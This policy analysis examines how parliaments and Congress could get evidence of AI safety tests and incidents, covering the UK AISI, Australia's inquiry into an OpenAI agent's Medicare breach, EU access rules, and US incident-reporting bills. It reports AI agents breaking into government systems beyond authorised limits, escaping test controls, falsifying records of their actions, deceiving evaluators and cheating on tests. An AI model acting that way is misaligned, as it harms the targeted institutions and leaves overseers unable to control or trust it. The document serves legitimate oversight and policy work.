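AISI sees far more than Parliament does. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs on 8 July that AISI already receives recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In the House of Lords, a member said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and that the company had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*.

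Parliament therefore knows that the tests took place, but there is no public sign that a committee has received the full results for any model. Parliament relies on ministers' answers and on what AISI publishes, such as the survey of AI capabilities described in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In a written answer in April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, Narayan said AISI's role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions.

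AISI's own access is not secure either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. American policy can also interrupt access. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said in July that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. He was probably referring to the June export order against Anthropic.

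Developers assured Byrne's committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met that threshold, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. Such witnesses can help a committee without access to test results learn what to investigate.

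The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee heard from large technology firms and the minister, and took advice from Karen Yeung, an academic in law and computer science. It focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so it had less need of agent logs. But it reached a similar conclusion about testing. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, no British regulator can test an AI system before release or stop a dangerous one.

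The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* criticizes it for letting the deadline pass without making any commitments. The government had earlier told another committee that it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but in November 2026 Byrne's committee was still asking for legal powers.

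### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, but that the company found no evidence of access to patients' records. Most of the dates below come from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

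| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the public uses to report security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
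| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies in Sydney |

After documenting the breach, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the government, which took another nine days to tell its own leader. A committee that looked only at the company would have missed the second delay.

Parliament had set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before anyone in government knew about the breach. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. He said staff had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical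 matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

Some of the information OpenAI gave Australia could help Congress. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and Kwon said it was checking tests back to November 2025, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). A committee could compare the number of organisations, which is not the number of incidents, with the 80 or so in California's complaint.

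Anthropic told the same hearing it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. In August, it had told Casar about a review of 141,006 test runs. The two figures probably come from different searches, and a committee could ask Anthropic what each search covered.

No private testimony from OpenAI to the committee is publicly known, but the company offered Services Australia's security team a briefing and supporting evidence. Any technical detail therefore probably went to the agency and not to Parliament.

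Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses and documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either chamber can jail a person for up to six months for contempt or fine a company up to A$25,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A summons would be very hard to enforce against someone in California. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens invited OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to Canberra on 1 October. Neither went, and OpenAI said the notice was too short, according to Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*. Stan also reported that a separate joint committee had not asked either of them to appear.

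OpenAI had given much the same reason for missing Hawley's hearing on 30 September, but Kwon flew to Sydney less than a week later. The most likely explanation is commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic want Australia to change its copyright law so they can train models there, and the government was deciding how strictly to regulate them. The joint committee was also friendlier than a Greens-led inquiry into data centres or a hearing called by a senator who had accused OpenAI of recklessness.

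On 12 October the committee advised Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Four weeks later the government announced that it would make independent evaluation and incident reporting compulsory. The final report has 46 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Neither the government's plan nor the recommendations are law yet.

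### The European Parliament's indirect route

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has stronger legal powers over AI developers than CAISI or AISI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear whether these duties cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

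The AI Act doesn't give the European Parliament a right to the files. It requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so members have to rely on their general powers. They can put questions to the Commission, which must answer. They can also set up a committee of inquiry into suspected failures to apply EU law, but it can't punish a company for not appearing. Parliament has instead withdrawn the entry passes of companies' lobbyists, including Monsanto's in 2017 and Amazon's in 2024.

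A 2010 agreement lets the European Commission and the European Parliament negotiate who may read confidential documents and how. The best-known precedent comes from the EU-US trade talks that began in 2013. At first, only a small group of members could read the most sensitive texts. In December 2015, the Commission agreed to let all 751 members read them in a secure room, where they could take notes but not make copies.

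Germany opened a similar room for its national legislators in early 2016. They could read for two hours at a time but could not bring phones or their own advisers, and many complained that the dense English legal text was hard to follow. Greenpeace published leaked drafts that May. Such rooms can give a whole legislature access to confidential documents, but two hours without an adviser would be almost useless for reading agent transcripts.

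### New York City

Local legislatures can also question AI companies. On 5 October, the day before the Sydney hearing, the New York City Council heard from current and recently departed employees of AI developers, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The city's charter lets council committees subpoena witnesses and documents only for inquiries connected to the city's affairs or the council's powers. The council would therefore have a good claim to records about an AI product that city agencies use, but a much weaker one to OpenAI's test logs. Its most useful contribution may be the former employees' public testimony, which a congressional committee can follow up.

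### When the government controls the majority

The British and Australian governments need a majority in the lower chamber to stay in office, so a vote to punish a minister for withholding AI test results would usually need support from the minister's own party. A government that loses control of the chamber can yield quickly. In December 2018, the Commons voted 311 to 293 to hold ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and the government published the advice the next day. In Congress, by contrast, the majority often opposes the president and wants his records, but he can resist for years without losing office.

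Governing-party members do criticise ministers. Seven of the eleven members of Byrne's committee and six of the twelve on the human rights committee belong to the governing Labour Party. Both committees called for laws that the Labour government had not introduced, although asking for a law is much easier than obtaining an embarrassing record. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, said that no country, including Britain, had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". Electing chairs by secret ballot probably encourages independence in the Commons, because party leaders can't simply appoint them.

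An upper chamber that the government doesn't control can also help a legislature obtain evidence. In Australia, the governing Labor Party lacks a Senate majority. The emails about Medicare became public on 23 November after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from outside the government.

Congress could copy that request almost immediately. If any of the 100 or more organisations OpenAI contacted are federal agencies, their notices are already in government files. A committee could ask every department for the security notices it has received from AI developers and the dates it passed them on. Executive privilege would be a weak objection, because the notices came from outside the government.

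Congress could also borrow the rule that only a minister can refuse the ISC, which would help with American agencies that delay without formally refusing. A statute could require the commerce secretary to deliver CAISI's results within 30 days or sign a refusal that gives the legal ground. If the secretary refused, the committee still wouldn't have the results, but it would know whom to question. Committees could make two other changes under their existing powers. They could appoint an independent technical adviser for each AI inquiry, as the human rights committee did, and they could insist that the adviser be allowed in when they negotiate a reading room.

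## Would standing duties to report work better than requests?

Britain's rule that only a minister can refuse would make refusals harder to hide, but a committee would still have to think of the question and want to ask it. Even when three members asked OpenAI how often it had lost control of its agents, they got no public answer. A law that required companies to report such incidents would not depend on a chair's curiosity or party. Such a law would probably work better than a request for alerting Congress to an incident, but worse for finding out what caused it. Most current laws and bills, though, send the details to an agency and give legislators only a summary.

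### What the states require

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that train frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models.

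The California Legislature gets much less. From 1 January 2027, the office must send it a yearly report with anonymised totals. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office may pass them to legislators or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A congressional committee could therefore ask California for OpenAI's reports without going through the company. California could refuse, and might well refuse while it is suing OpenAI.

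California's definition of what a company must report is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under a different heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the agents falsified records of their actions, but OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the risk was not catastrophic. If most of the 80 or so incidents in California's complaint were similar, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report many of them.

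New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans, though they can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. They will also have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office must issue annual reports. The reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation could delay the report.

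Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists all three as state statutes the bill is meant to override. The bill would stop states from setting their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for AI developers.

### What Congress would receive from the federal bills

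| Proposal | New evidence | What Congress would receive | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Proof of reasonable precautions, and tests by government auditors | Nothing specific reported | Stalled in September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | Compulsory federal evaluations of advanced models | A plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the evaluations | No vote reported |
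| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, audits and outside assessments | Anonymised yearly totals, copies of emergency orders, and a GAO report on the assessors | In two House committees, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Incident reports within 7 days | Notice to ten leaders and chairs, within 48 hours if the danger is imminent | No committee action reported |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Public information on training data and algorithms | The same as the public | No vote reported |

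The Senate talks attracted the most attention. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products, though nobody had publicly defined "reasonable".

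The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the election, according to Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Public accounts of the draft mention no duty to share the companies' proof or the auditors' results with Congress. Without one, committees would have to ask the Commerce Department for them, as they now do for CAISI's results.

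A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would go further than requests for proof. It would make developers of advanced models take part in an evaluation programme at the Energy Department, which would then have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan could contain useful findings, but the bill doesn't guarantee that Congress would get the results for each model. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

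The most detailed reporting rules are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced in July. It would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Its definition of an incident resembles California's but includes any loss of control, even if no one is injured, so the Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified.

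The under secretary would have to restrict the reports to people with a specific need to know. Starting by 1 January 2028, Congress would receive "anonymized and aggregated information" once a year, minus anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the individual reports. If California's attorney general opted in, that office would learn about an incident automatically, while a congressional committee chair might have to subpoena the Commerce Department.

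The first report to Congress could also be almost empty. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the reporting system wouldn't have to open until 28 December, four days before the report was due.

Congress would learn more about the government's own actions under the bill. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress would receive each order, along with twice-yearly reports on the use of this power. After the June order against Anthropic, senators had to ask for the reasons by letter.

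A less prominent bill would alert Congress faster. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced, would require developers to report to the commerce secretary within seven days. If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten people: the two party leaders in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. The list omits ranking members, so from January eight of the ten would be Democrats. It also omits the homeland security committees, including the one Hassan will chair.

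Moran's bill seems to set a 30-day deadline for less urgent reports, but the drafting is unclear. The clause refers to reports submitted under "paragraph (2)", and the nearest paragraph with that number covers only follow-up reports. Read literally, the clause could require the secretary to tell the ten about a follow-up report without having told them about the original. The secretary would also only have to "inform" them of a report, not provide it.

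The bill covers near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious, and it restricts governments' use of a report to regulate or sue the company that filed it. This should make companies more candid. The drawback is that a state like California couldn't base a lawsuit on such a report, though it could still sue using evidence it found independently.

### What the deadlines would have changed

The known dates of OpenAI's incidents give a rough idea of how much these bills would help. OpenAI's responders found signs of a compromise on 5 July 2026. If those signs counted as a reportable incident, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 8 July, the day the events that led to the Hugging Face breach began. Moran's bill would have required one by 12 July, four days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

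The difference is larger for the Australian Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented by 12 August but didn't report to Australia until 10 September. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 15 August and Moran's bill by 19 August. But both reports would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and neither bill would require the department to warn the victim.

These comparisons assume that OpenAI's staff recognised what they were seeing, which they failed to do in May. A reporting duty doesn't help with incidents a company misses. It could even discourage a company from looking for them, since the company has to report only incidents it knows about or reasonably believes occurred. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring audits and outside assessments as well as reports.

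Another objection is that a government file describing how models escaped their controls would be very attractive to spies. Both bills require the Commerce Department to protect the reports, but that requirement could also become a reason to refuse Congress access to them.

### The House letter, and the veto

Obernolte and Trahan both signed the September letter in which ten House members asked for AI legislation, FedScoop reported. But the bills that ExecutiveGov linked to the letter would give Congress little safety evidence. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act comes closest, by having the Federal Trade Commission set rules for public reports on training data and algorithms. The others deal with research resources, federal agencies' own use of AI, and environmental effects.

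All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for this kind of federal minimum, and for compulsory independent audits, in a September letter published by ARI (2026).

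Maria Cantwell, the expected chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own outline in October. It would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need and to report serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. As chair, she could easily add a requirement to send the incident reports to her committee.

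OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt incident-reporting rules and independent assessments, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in a single national rule, but its support makes it harder for opponents to argue that reporting would cripple the industry.

President Trump is the main obstacle to a law requiring standing reports. On 14 September he said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took to mean he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Solender notes, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass one and at least 11 to override a veto.

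The most promising route to a standing duty to report is probably the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump did veto it in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Lau and colleagues reported that members of both parties were already trying in November to add chip export rules to this year's bill. A short provision creating a duty to notify Congress about serious incidents would fit into the bill much more easily than a full system of audits and licences.

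### Employees who go to Congress

Congress can also learn about incidents from employees, without waiting for a company or an agency. How well the law protects these employees depends on who they work for and whether anyone has broken a law.

Federal employees have the clearest protection, because a statute guarantees their right to give information to Congress. A CAISI tester who thought officials had softened a finding could therefore tell a committee, but could not disclose classified material to people without access to it.

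Employees of publicly traded companies have narrower protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids these companies from retaliating against employees who tell a member of Congress about suspected fraud or securities violations. This could cover an employee who showed that a company had lied to shareholders about its safety record, but it wouldn't cover one who only believed that the company's tests were dangerous.

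An employee could also face a lawsuit over trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. But no federal law limits AI agents' escapes from tests, so an engineer who gave a senator logs of an escape might have no violation to report and no immunity.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also lists who they can report to, including the state attorney general and "a federal authority". Courts haven't decided whether a congressional committee counts as one.

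The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would settle most of these questions. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former workers who tell a regulator, a member of Congress or a committee about a violation of federal law or about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract couldn't waive these rights. As of early December, neither chamber appeared to have passed the bill.

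Insiders are a poor source of regular evidence for Congress. They come forward when they are alarmed or angry, usually know only part of the company, and may be mistaken. They may help a committee most by describing which records exist, so that it can write a narrow subpoena instead of an overbroad one like the first demand to Backpage.

### What Jacob Coxon's resignation achieved

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that an insider can influence Congress without giving it any records. Reuters reported that he announced his departure publicly, saying that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, members of both parties were promoting new and existing AI bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed his warning among the reasons lawmakers were under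 pressure.

His effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events. The heads of several AI companies called for slower development that week, and METR's review of the Hugging Face incident had come out less than three weeks earlier.

Coxon is not reported to have given Congress any documents. He reported what people in the industry believe, which is useful, but a committee can't check those beliefs against records. By contrast, before former Facebook employee Frances Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which her lawyers gave to securities regulators and, in redacted form, to Congress. Senators could then ask Facebook about its own research on teenagers instead of relying on Haugen's opinion of the company.

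Her disclosures still haven't led Congress to pass a major social media law, so documents don't guarantee legislation either. But they gave investigators and courts material to use for years. A resignation without documents may draw more attention for a week but give investigators and courts much less to use.

### Three designs for regular access

Congress could also design its own arrangements for regular access to this evidence. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has tried these arrangements with AI developers on behalf of Congress.

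| Design | Leaks | Selective reporting | Overload | Capture by the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure reading room for agent logs | Low risk, because files stay in the room | High, unless staff receive a complete index | Very high | Low |
| Evaluators inside companies who also report to Congress | Moderate | Fairly low | Low for Congress | High over time |
| Automatic notice of serious incidents | Moderate, and higher with more recipients | High, because the company applies the definition | Depends on the threshold | Low |

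A permanent reading room would spare committees from negotiating access after each incident. Cleared staff from both parties could choose a random sample of test runs every month, which would make it risky for a company to clean up only the runs it expected them to read. But the volume of material would overwhelm an ordinary committee office, and if nobody visited the room, Congress would be falsely reassured. The room would make sense only if technical staff were assigned to use it.

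Evaluators inside a company could do much of that reading. The Australian committee recommended this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will accept embedded outside evaluators. Under a similar provision in the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The organization's reports would have to disclose any material limits on its access, and would go to the government and the developer at the same time. These rules would answer the main complaints about METR's review of OpenAI.

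However, each developer would choose its own evaluator under the bill, and a strict evaluator could lose the contract. The GAO would report every year on whether the evaluators were independent. Congress could reduce the problem further by having the government assign and rotate them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and limits how long they stay at one plant to keep them independent.

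Congress could receive the evaluators' reports directly, but it probably couldn't control the evaluators if they also had power to stop a company's work. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The rules for inspectors general are a workable model for evaluators' warnings. An inspector general must immediately tell the head of the agency about especially serious problems, and the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days. Evaluators could likewise immediately warn the commerce secretary, who would have to send the warning to Congress within seven days and could add comments but not withhold it.

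Automatic notice would be the cheapest of these designs, and Congress already uses it elsewhere. Federal agencies must notify several committees within seven days of a major breach of their computer systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends Congress an annual report on "abnormal occurrences", which describes each event separately. Either kind of report would give a committee more information about an AI incident than the anonymised totals in the FRONTIER Act.

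The threshold for reporting would have to be high enough to keep the number of notices manageable. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, Congress would receive more than one notice a day, and members would soon stop reading them. Moran's definition could produce many more notices, because it includes attempts by a model to deceive its evaluators, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests. Under a better rule, Congress would receive individual notices only when a model reached a system outside its authorised limits or the developer lost the ability to stop it. Other incidents would go in a quarterly list.

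Each notice could list only the date, the model, what it reached, when the company noticed and whom it told. None of this would reveal a training method or help anyone repeat an attack, so a leak would do little harm. Sending the notices to ranking members as well as chairs would keep both parties informed after a change of majority. To catch omissions, committee staff could compare the notices with the evaluators' reports and with complaints from victims, who have no reason to apply the company's definition of an incident.
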